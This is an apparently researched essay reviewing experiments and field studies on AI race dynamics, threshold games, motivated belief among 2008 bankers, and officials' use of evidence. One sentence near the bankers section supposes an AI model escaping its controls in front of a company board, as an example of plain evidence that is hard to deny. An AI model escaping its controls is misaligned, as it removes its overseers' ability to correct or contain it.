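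Fernández Domingos and Han also ran regressions they had not planned, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Its coefficient was 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) when the regression also included the player's own first move. A coefficient of 0.640 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9. For a player who was roughly level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, it would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

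The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. The coefficient for being one step ahead was −0.238 in the first version (not significant, p = 0.113) and −0.296 in the second (barely significant, p = 0.048). Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a positive number, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler regressions that average over these situations also give small positive coefficients, neither significant at the 5% level.

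Even the effect of the opponent's move is uncertain. The experiment did not assign these moves at random, and each player was reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects. The opponent's coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression they preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

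Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. However, as they acknowledge, every player in their experiment had one rival and raced for the same prize. To test whether competition causes Unsafe choices, they would have needed some players to develop alone or race for a smaller prize. Some players might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival because it paid more in each round. Those who chose Unsafe after an opponent did might have feared losing, but they might also have been retaliating or copying.

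The experiment did vary one incentive, the risk that players faced for being reckless. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect. This is as much a problem for the view that heavier penalties are enough as for the view that people act sensibly once they know the danger. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, and only if she won or tied, whereas an AI disaster could also ruin the company's rivals and harm the public.

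### A disaster that everyone shares

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a danger that threatens a whole group. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, without telling them that the game was about climate change. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

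Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had paid.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster. The other two failed because one member gave much less than pledged. None of the ten groups with the uncertain threshold avoided it. These groups pooled 77 chips on average, compared with 151 in the groups that knew the threshold. They had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but 82% of the students then gave less than they had promised.

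The costs explain the difference. Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the other nine members have put in 15 chips each. The tenth member pays €6 for the last 15 chips, gets €0.75 back through the pool, and saves herself €15, so she does better to pay. If she expects the others to give nothing, she keeps her money because she cannot reach 150 alone. Her best choice depends on what she expects from the others, so the group has a coordination problem, as in an assurance game. A pledge is believable because a member who trusts the others to contribute gains by keeping it.

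Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the pool already holds 150 chips. One more chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. She also gets €0.05 back through the pool, so she pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20. The ten members together gain €2 from the chip, so buying it is good for the group but not for her, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. No single chip makes much difference here, whereas one missing chip can cost everyone €15 when the threshold is known.

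Ignorance about the size of the loss, by contrast, did no harm. Ten more groups knew that the threshold was 150 but knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 if they missed it. All ten avoided the disaster. Even the smallest possible loss was more than the €5.25 a member could save by giving nothing, so learning the exact figure could not have changed her choice.

A second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), examines how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the person who buys it. This covers the €1 price only if w is no more than about 15.8. The experiment tested ranges narrower and wider than this with 500 students.

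| Possible thresholds | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the results from 2012, so the two papers probably share those sessions and should not count as independent confirmation.

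This is the clearest laboratory case of information changing what a group does, because prices and losses were the same in every row. More precise information helped by raising what each student gained from her own contribution, not by correcting false beliefs, since even the students who faced a wide range knew the odds exactly. Such information could therefore help even among AI leaders who already agree that the technology is dangerous.

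It would have to be very precise, though. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no group, and only narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a difference. Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real companies do not know exactly where safe capability ends, and research that halves a very wide range of estimates might make no difference.

Even groups that know exactly how much they must give to avoid disaster fail more often when the amount is larger. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round version online with 750 people in groups of five. When groups knew the exact threshold, all of them reached it if it required half of their money, and 64% did if it required three quarters. Among groups that knew only a wide range around the higher threshold, 28% gave enough to reach the midpoint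 of that range.

Hurlstone and his co-authors also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. These groups started with a wide range centred on the lower threshold, then learned that the real threshold was higher and lay within a narrow range. They raised their contributions sharply, but even with the most precise warning only 36% reached the new midpoint, which is not significantly better than 28%. They had spent five rounds aiming too low, and the rules capped what they could give in each remaining round. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a similarly precise warning did not change the expected threshold, and the chance of avoiding disaster more than doubled. Warnings about AI could also come too late if companies have already committed money to new data centres and promised release dates.

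These experiments do not establish that information works for shared disasters but fails in races, because the games differ in too many other ways. Players in the races could not send each other messages, and their risk grew steadily with each Unsafe choice, with no threshold to avoid. Either difference might explain why they ignored the change from 60% to 90%. In a better test, pairs would race towards a disaster that hits both players, and researchers would tell only some pairs where its threshold is.

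### Role-play with experts and officials

Role-play exercises involve people closer to the real decisions, but give up most of this control. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full session takes four to five hours, according to *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that racing destabilised the simulated world, and that teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

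Games like the one described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* are weak evidence about real races, because whether racing ends badly in them depends largely on what the designers and moderators already believe. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played the game in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator supplied the consequence by telling the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The observers were also the people running the game, and they had no comparison group that played with better information or weaker rivals. Researchers can still learn from such a game what knowledgeable people try when they feel pressed, and they may notice moves that a modeller would miss.

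Exercises with serving officials have mostly posed a different problem. The research organisation RAND simulates meetings of the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Another report in the series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in an AI-related crisis.

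These participants resemble the people whose decisions are in dispute much more than students do. However, they worked together to respond to an emergency, so the exercises can show what advice officials give in a crisis, but not whether they would hold back while a rival went ahead. Shamir and colleagues reasonably designed theirs to help officials engage with emerging risks, not to test what drives their decisions.

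### From students to executives

The stakes in all the paid experiments were small. The racing players could earn a bonus of up to £5, and the Magdeburg students could lose €15 in the main version of their game. Some people may accept a 90% chance of losing £2 because they find the race fun. An executive risks her career and fortune, and perhaps her life, but she also competes for a far larger prize, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make her more careful.

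Anonymity could also have made the Magdeburg students' pledges either less or more reliable than promises between AI companies. The students knew each other only by assigned letters, so breaking a pledge did not damage a student's reputation. The head of an AI company makes promises under her own name and will deal with the same rivals, regulators and employees again, which might make her promises easier to trust. But she also answers to investors and a board and could be dismissed for losing a race, pressures the students did not face.

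Executives may also be bolder than students. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices in either the AI race experiment or the 2012 threshold experiment. This is weak evidence that the structure of the game matters more than the boldness of the players. The AI race experiment measured boldness with gambles worth at most £1.40, which may be a poor guide to how someone acts when a whole company is at risk.

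The differences between groups in these experiments are more likely to carry over to executives than the overall rates are. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but that figure is almost useless for estimating how often an AI company cuts corners. The reason a known threshold makes pledges believable applies to anyone who would lose more from the disaster than from helping to prevent it.

That reasoning also requires everyone to accept the same threshold. The students all heard the same odds from an experimenter who had no reason to mislead them. Executives hear conflicting accounts of the danger from their own staff, their competitors and their critics. An executive who profits from the most reassuring estimate may come to believe it.

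## When incentives shape beliefs: laboratory studies and the bankers of 2008

When an executive holds a motivated belief, her incentives have led her to get the facts wrong, though she may seem to face an information constraint. Changing what she stands to lose might therefore do more to correct the error than giving her a better forecast. Most research on how incentives shape beliefs comes from laboratories, but economists have also studied whether the bankers who dealt in mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis saw the danger coming.

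### Declining to look

The simplest way to keep a convenient belief is to avoid facts that would contradict it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked students to choose between two ways of dividing money with another person. Option A paid the student $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid each $5. About three quarters chose B.

In a second version, the students still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the other person would get. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, so that A gave $5 and B gave $1. Students could find out for free by clicking a button. Some chose not to, and the students as a group behaved significantly less generously than those who had seen all the payoffs.

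A student who clicks to see which option is better for the other person, and then picks it, earns $5 half the time and $6 half the time, and the other person always gets $5. If she takes A without clicking, she earns $6 and the other person gets $3 on average. Clicking therefore costs her 50 cents on average and gives the other person $2 more. A student who gave up a whole dollar to help someone else in the first version should be happy to click. Dana and colleagues conclude that students made many of the fair choices in the first version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

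Information has no value here to a student who cares only about money, because she takes A whatever she learns. It has negative value to a student who would feel obliged to choose B if she knew the truth, because by her own judgment she is better off not knowing.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. But the size of the effect varies a lot. In a later experiment with a similar design, 78% of the players looked at the payoffs, and selfish choices were about as common as when everyone could see them.

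Dana and colleagues also tried a version with two deciders, in which the third person lost out only if both chose selfishly. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), each decider was then much more likely to choose the selfish option. Both had full information, but each could share the blame. An AI company in a race has both excuses, since it can leave a worrying question uninvestigated and can point out that its rivals would have caused the harm anyway.

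### Discounting bad news

People who do look at the evidence may still weigh it unevenly. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews two experiments, one by Eil and Rao and one by Möbius and colleagues, in which researchers gave people several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ ranked against others' and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. The participants adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score at the end. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, which suggests that participants could reason properly when they didn't mind what the answer was.

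Money can have the same effect as vanity. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou also describes, people learned whether they would buy or sell at a future price and then predicted that price. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though they earned more for being accurate. Choi and Lou found a similar pattern among professional fund managers, whose confidence they measured by how far their active trades moved their portfolios from the market index. After a good year, managers strayed further from the index, but after a bad year they did not move back towards it. This one-sided learning hurt their later performance.

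### Believing one's own sales pitch

Company leaders spend much of their time persuading investors, customers and recruits, and persuading others can change what the persuader believes. This is hard to study outside a laboratory because people usually argue for what they already think. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoids this problem by studying international debating competitions, where the organisers announce a motion, assign each team a side at random, and give the teams 15 minutes to prepare.

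The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, covering 19 motions. Just before each debate, they asked the debaters how likely some factual statements were to be true. For a motion about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

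Before they knew the motion, debaters on the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the sides differed by 7.2 percentage points, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case. The competition judges, who had no side, gave answers about halfway between the two, so each side had moved by three or four points. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, with a gap of 5.9 points between the sides. Their donations to charities connected with the motion barely changed before the debate.

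The effect on factual beliefs was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but hard to remove. After debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs had fallen to 5.1 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no measurable effect on factual beliefs and reduced the gap in confidence by a statistically insignificant amount. More experienced debaters showed about half the bias in factual beliefs but just as much in confidence.

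The debaters may not have wanted to believe their own side. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for it than against it, and this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. They may simply have forgotten to allow for having looked for arguments on only one side. An executive who spends a week preparing a pitch to investors could make the same mistake without wanting to deceive herself.

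*Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment by two of the same researchers that gives more support to the idea that the bias serves a purpose. Participants became more confident of their ability when they learned they could earn money by convincing others of it, and participants whom the experimenters made more confident were more persuasive. Schwardmann and colleagues found only weak evidence of such a benefit among debaters.

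They also compare their results with earlier laboratory studies, which found effects almost five times as large on average. In one of these, by Chen and Gesche, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment persuaded themselves as well. They became 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, even though it could cost them money.

### How denial spreads through a group

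All of these people formed their beliefs more or less alone, whereas executives work among colleagues who have heard the same warnings. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* suggests that a biased belief is much easier to keep when one's peers share it. Bénabou models why this might happen even if people learn nothing from each other.

Each member of a group decides whether to continue a joint project or stop. Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is good with probability q. The project is worth θH if the news is good and θL if it is bad. A member's result depends on her own decision, with weight α, and on the average decision of the others, with weight 1 − α. Members also enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from expecting failure, and s measures how much these feelings matter compared with the outcome itself. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop, or put it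 out of her mind and continue.

An example with invented numbers shows how denial can spread. Suppose that the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, that q is 0.8, α is 0.2 and s is 0.25, and that the effort of carrying on lowers a member's payoff by 0.1. If she carries on after bad news, she loses another 0.2 through her own share of the damage. Denial therefore lowers her payoff by 0.3, whatever the others do.

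- If the others face the news, they stop, and a member who also faces it has nothing to dread. If she denies it, she looks forward to a success worth 1, which gives her 0.25 of pleasure. This is less than the 0.3 that denial costs, so she faces the news too.
- If the others deny the news, they carry on, and a member who faces it expects to lose 0.8 through their actions. Her dread costs her 0.2. If she denies the news as well, she expects a result of 0.6 on average, which gives her 0.15 of pleasure. Denial improves her feelings by 0.35 in total, which is more than it costs, so she joins in.

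(She expects 0.6 and not 1 because she knows her own habits. She would remember the news as good either way, so she falls back on the original 80% chance that it was.)

The same people, with the same information, could thus end up either all realistic or all in denial. Bénabou shows that, for some range of s, both outcomes can sustain themselves if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the loss a member suffers from the others' denial when the news is bad. It must exceed the left-hand side, which is the chance of bad news times the difference in value between a good project and a bad one. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the left-hand side is 0.4. The condition can hold only if θL is negative, meaning that carrying on after bad news does harm. If θL is positive, the others' optimism benefits everyone, so bad news is less painful and each member has less reason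 to deny it.

A report that tells members what they have already heard would not break this kind of denial. Members are in a kind of assurance game, where each needs the others to be willing to admit the truth. Leaders matter most because their decisions most affect everyone's prospects. In a version of the model with a hierarchy, subordinates follow their leaders into realism or denial.

Worse news can make a group either more or less realistic. It makes carrying on by mistake more harmful, which favours realism, but it also makes the damage done by colleagues in denial more frightening, which favours denial. In the invented example the first effect is larger. The second can be larger when members' fates are closely tied together, or when they had strong reason to expect good news, and a group that was realistic about a moderate danger can then start to deny a severe one.

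The model shows that shared denial is possible among people who respond sensibly to their own feelings, but not how common it is. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole company or market, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries. He also cited early evidence about bankers.

### Did the bankers know?

Banks securitise mortgages by bundling them and selling investors a share of the payments. House prices in 20 US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, while this business boomed, then fell by more than 30% by 2011. Many people concluded that the bankers had known the boom would end badly and carried on because their bonuses rewarded it. If so, warning them would have given them no new information.

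Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. They took the names of mid-level managers from the attendance list of a large 2006 securitisation conference and traced their property transactions through public records. A home is a large investment of a person's own money, and the managers' bonuses didn't depend on when they bought one. A manager who expected a crash should have sold, or at least avoided buying more, between 2004 and 2006.

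The managers instead bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones. Their property did significantly worse than that of analysts at similar financial firms who followed large companies outside homebuilding, and worse than that of lawyers who did not specialise in real estate. The analysts probably received large bonuses in the same years, so high pay alone does not explain the managers' purchases. The managers also sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

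This is good evidence that the typical manager did not foresee a general collapse in house prices, but weaker evidence about what managers thought of the loans they were selling. They were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit) themselves, and in e-mails that emerged in later lawsuits, some staff called their own products garbage. Someone could know a particular bundle of loans was bad and still think houses in general were a safe investment. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against the shares of housing companies.

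A false belief also need not be a motivated one. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who processed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. Two details suggest that incentives played some part. First, managers who worked on the selling side of the business did particularly badly with their own homes, as the experiments with debaters and advisers would predict. But bankers weren't assigned to those jobs at random, and optimists may have chosen them. Second, in a preliminary draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), lawyers who specialised in real estate did better than the managers. So informed people outside the industry could be cautious, unless those lawyers were just lucky.

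Foote and colleagues, whose research Bénabou summarises, found that banks' analysts understood fairly well how mortgage investments would perform if house prices fell. The analysts' mistake was to assign a very low probability to a fall, even after prices had started to drop nationwide.

### What their bosses stood to lose

Chief executives had more power over how much risk a bank took. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers the chief executives of 95 US financial firms, most of them banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the firm worth more than eight times his total 2006 pay. If bad incentives had caused the crisis, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have come through it best.

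Banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did worse in the crisis, if anything. An increase of one standard deviation in this exposure went with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Large cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse results. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that chief executives sold their shares before the crash, so the executives suffered very large losses themselves. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they thought would please shareholders and did not expect the outcome.

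This finding counts against the idea that the chief executives were cheating their shareholders. But shareholders can themselves profit from gambles whose worst losses fall on others, because a bank borrows most of its money and the government insures its deposits. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that a chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may therefore take more risk. They also note that chief executives may have feared losing their jobs if they had refused to expand their banks as fast as competitors did. Either would be an incentive constraint, although neither explains why the chief executives kept their shares.

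Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) counted what the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out before the two investment banks collapsed in 2008. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) gives figures of this kind for executives whose companies collapsed. In 2000, they held an average of $140 million in stock. Over the next eight years, they received an average of $49 million in cash and sold an average of $197 million in stock before losing the rest. Dick Fuld, the head of Lehman, lost about $1 billion on paper, but by then he had taken out $533 million in bonuses and share sales, far more than the $301 million in stock he started with.

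Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton extended this argument to the 14 largest US financial institutions. According to *Another CEO scandal* in Maclean's, they found that between 2000 and 2008 chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, and that their earnings exceeded their losses on shares in 2008 by $649 million. The first figure is less damning than it looks, because people who receive much of their pay in shares have good reason to sell some every year and little reason to buy more, whatever they think of the company.

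The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they look at different years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start with the shares chief executives held in 2006 and ask whether they sold them before the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues ask whether executives made money overall from 2000 onward. Both can be right. Fuld's sales of $471 million in stock partly protected him against failure, but he would hardly have kept his remaining shares if he had known that failure was coming.

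Neither approach shows what the executives would have done with better information. If Fuld had learned in 2006 that Lehman would fail in two years, he would presumably have changed course or sold everything. If he had learned only that his strategy carried a substantial risk of failure in any given year, he might have continued, because he could keep what he was paid in each good year. To tell whether incentives or a lack of information led him to take the risk, researchers would need to know what he would have earned by being careful and how large he thought the risk was, and they can't learn either from share sales.

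### Getting through to people with a stake in the answer

The experiments suggest that some kinds of advice work better than others against a motivated belief. When leaders might avoid looking at unwelcome information, it helps to remove that option. Most of Dana and colleagues' students acted fairly when they were shown the other person's payoff. Requiring AI companies to send every director the results of safety tests would serve a similar purpose, though directors could still discount what they read.

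More argument seems to do little to change what people believe about a position they still have to defend. Before the hour of debate in the debating competitions, debaters whose political leanings favoured a motion were 4.6 percentage points more inclined to accept facts that supported it. Afterwards they were only 1.4 points more inclined to do so, but the gap between the assigned sides hardly changed. The debaters apparently took in the new arguments but used them to revise only the opinions they did not currently have to argue for. Officials who have publicly committed themselves to a policy may read evidence in the same way.

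An adviser with no stake in the outcome has an advantage here. The judges at the competitions had a 69% chance of winning the prize for accuracy with a typical answer, compared with 65% to 66% for the debaters, though some of this difference may come from the judges' experience. A neutral adviser would help only leaders who wanted one. When experimenters let people in a game like Dana and colleagues' choose their own advisers, about a quarter avoided information and looked for an adviser who would suppress it.

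Changing the stakes could also work, but making executives hold their shares for longer may backfire. Bhagat and Bolton propose, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, that executives should be unable to sell their shares until two to four years after they leave. This makes sense for executives who knowingly take risks and plan to sell before the losses come. But in Bénabou's model, people who cannot get out are the most prone to denial, because so much of their future depends on what their colleagues do. Being locked in therefore gives an executive more reason to avoid a disaster, but also more reason to deny that one is coming. Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did poorly, which is consistent with this but has other explanations. It may help more to reduce what such an executive loses by admitting the problem, for instance by protecting the jobs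 of people who recommend a delay.

Evidence can also be so plain that it is hard to deny. In Bénabou's model, making denial harder always favours realism. An AI model that escapes its controls in front of the board is harder to forget than an estimate that one might escape. But such evidence usually arrives late, as it did for the banks' analysts, who even then still treated a further fall in prices as unlikely.

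### What would count against it

Critics can fairly object that motivated belief doesn't predict whether the head of an AI company will be optimistic or worried about safety, because it can explain either. Optimism helps her attract investors, and worry makes her work seem important.

Researchers can test the idea that incentives shape beliefs by saying in advance which belief the incentives favour, then comparing people whose stakes differ. The debating study could have failed this test, and it more or less did on one measure, the donations before the debate. The IQ experiments passed because the bias disappeared when participants no longer cared about the answer. If it had persisted, ordinary bad reasoning would have been the better explanation. Similarly, if analysts outside the mortgage business had bought homes as eagerly as the managers did, there would be no reason to think the managers'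 jobs had affected their judgement.

Comparisons between insiders and outsiders are never conclusive, because people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Following the same people as their stakes change would give better evidence. If employees of AI companies judged the danger the same way before and after they sold their shares or left for a university, their financial interest probably had not caused their optimism.

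## Field experiments that gave officials better evidence

Economists and political scientists have tested whether a lack of information constrains officials by giving some of them new evidence without changing their budgets, voters or careers.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds a convention for incoming mayors every four years. The researchers studied 1,818 mayors who attended in 2016 and ran towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to an optional 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter explained how to send taxpayers a reminder letter and described trials in which such letters had worked. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%, and a reminder that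 also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

About 38% of the invited mayors came, and fewer than 1% of the others did. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the towns' mayors and tax officials without knowing whom the researchers had invited. About 32% of the uninvited group said their town sent reminders. Attending the session raised the share who said this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

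The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, because mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on tax collection to begin with. They then attributed the whole difference between the groups, only about four points, to the mayors who attended. The resulting estimate of the effect of attending is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

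Even if the estimate is exactly right, the session left most decisions unchanged. If 32% of the mayors who came would have sent reminders anyway, the session changed the decisions of about 15% of the rest. The others in that group heard the same evidence and still sent no reminders, either because it did not convince them or because something else prevented them.

The session made officials' beliefs more accurate. In the uninvited group, estimates of how much reminders raise compliance were off by about seven percentage points from the presenter's figure of 12%. Attending cut this error by 1.4 points, and estimates also improved among tax staff who had not attended. But some mayors may only have learned that reminders exist, or might have followed a recommendation even without research behind it. Either explanation would still mean that mayors had lacked information, but neither would show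 that they respond to evidence itself.

The mayors also had good reason to adopt reminders, which cost little and bring in money that a mayor can spend. The experiment therefore tested how officials respond when they learn of a cheap way to get something they already want. Mayors in their final term attended and adopted reminders about as readily as those who could run again, though the sample is too small to rule out a difference.

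### Paying to know

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their town. Each official received 100 tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could spend some of them to learn the result of a trial from Colombia, Jamaica or the United States. On average, officials were willing to spend tickets worth about $36, based on the researchers' assumptions about a ticket's value.

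Most officials also used what they learned. On average, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the trial's result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave bad news about the programme as much weight as good news, unlike the people in the IQ experiments who discounted bad news about themselves. This may be because a disappointing result from Jamaica did not reflect badly on a Brazilian mayor.

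Officials who became more optimistic about the programme then offered more tickets for practical advice on running one. Childhood programmes are much more expensive than letters, so this hints that evidence can also create interest in costly policies. However, the officials were offering their own tickets, not the town's money, and the researchers did not track whether anyone started a programme.

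The trials of reminder letters were public, so if officials value evidence this much, it is odd that they had not already looked for it. Hjort and colleagues don't settle why, but one reason may be that nobody rewards officials for looking. Research to Action's *Engaging policy audiences* (2019) describes an experiment by Rogger and Somani in Ethiopia, where giving civil servants an incentive to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced the errors in their beliefs. These civil servants had lacked information partly because of their incentives.

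### American cities and their own trials

The Brazilian mayors heard about other people's research, whereas *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) looked at what officials do with evidence from trials they have run themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments change people's behaviour through small changes in wording and design. The trials tested letters, emails and text messages that encouraged people to do things such as pay overdue fines or turn up for a police entrance exam. City staff helped design each trial and dealt with legal and political objections before it began. Afterwards, the team presented the results to the city's leaders.

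Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues contacted all 67 departments involved and asked what they had sent out since. The departments had adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. How well a message had worked made little difference to whether they adopted it. They adopted 25% of the messages that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant benefit. Staff had probably not forgotten the results, because those who mentioned them years later recalled them correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

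The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept sending the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where it was new. This gap of 55 percentage points does not shrink when DellaVigna and colleagues compare trials within the same city and allow for other differences. The 118 people they asked to predict the gap, mostly researchers, guessed 11 points on average.

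The table combines this with the trial results, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Result of the trial | City already sent the message | Message was new |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 9 of 10 adopted | 1 of 23 adopted |
| No significant benefit | 5 of 11 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

Departments that already sent a message seem to have followed the evidence about how to word it, although with only 21 trials this could be chance. Departments that would have had to set up a new mailing almost never adopted the message, even when a trial had shown that it worked. Cities dropped some new messages that had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points.

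Cities were not randomly assigned to new or existing messages, so some hidden difference between the cities could explain the gap. The gap was about the same for emails as for letters, so printing and postage do not explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. They also asked staff in cities that had dropped successful messages, and 45 officials elsewhere, what would help most. Both groups rated support from senior decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

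Inertia is hard to classify as a problem of either information or incentives. If an employee knows that a letter works but doesn't send it because her manager expects other things of her, she is responding to an incentive. But nobody loses anything if she sends the letter, and the manager could solve the problem by telling her to send it. This obstacle is much weaker than the prospect of losing customers to a rival, yet because of it the cities missed about two thirds of the improvement they could have had.

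DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs of a similar pattern. They estimate that in towns that already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42% of attending mayors to improve its wording, compared with 3% who were persuaded to start sending one in towns that did not. The 42% estimate has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a model that assumes no difference between the two groups fits the data about as well.

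Earlier studies listed by DellaVigna and colleagues found that private companies also leave useful evidence unused. In one study of 132 football makers in Pakistan, researchers provided evidence of a more efficient way to make balls, and only 14% of the firms later made more than 1,000 balls that way. At Indian textile plants where consultants had introduced 38 standard management practices, 46% of the practices were in use nine years later. Neither group faced a conflict between profit and safety, so their managers had less reason than the head of an AI company to ignore what they learned.

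### How officials read a result

Even an official who wants evidence may misread it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed government officials, aid workers and researchers. They recruited 162 of 526 eligible people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, and added others from the banks' headquarters and past workshops. Participants estimated how likely various effects of an aid programme were, saw new results, and then revised their estimates. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how good and how precise the results were.

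Someone who combines old beliefs and new evidence correctly moves from her first estimate towards the new result by a fraction

k = v² / (v² + s²)

where v is the uncertainty in her first estimate and s is the uncertainty in the new result, both measured as standard deviations. Suppose that an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 4 points, with a v of 2, and a study finds an effect of 10 points. If s is 2, k is 0.5 and she should now expect 7 points. If s is 4, k is 0.2 and she should expect only 5.2.

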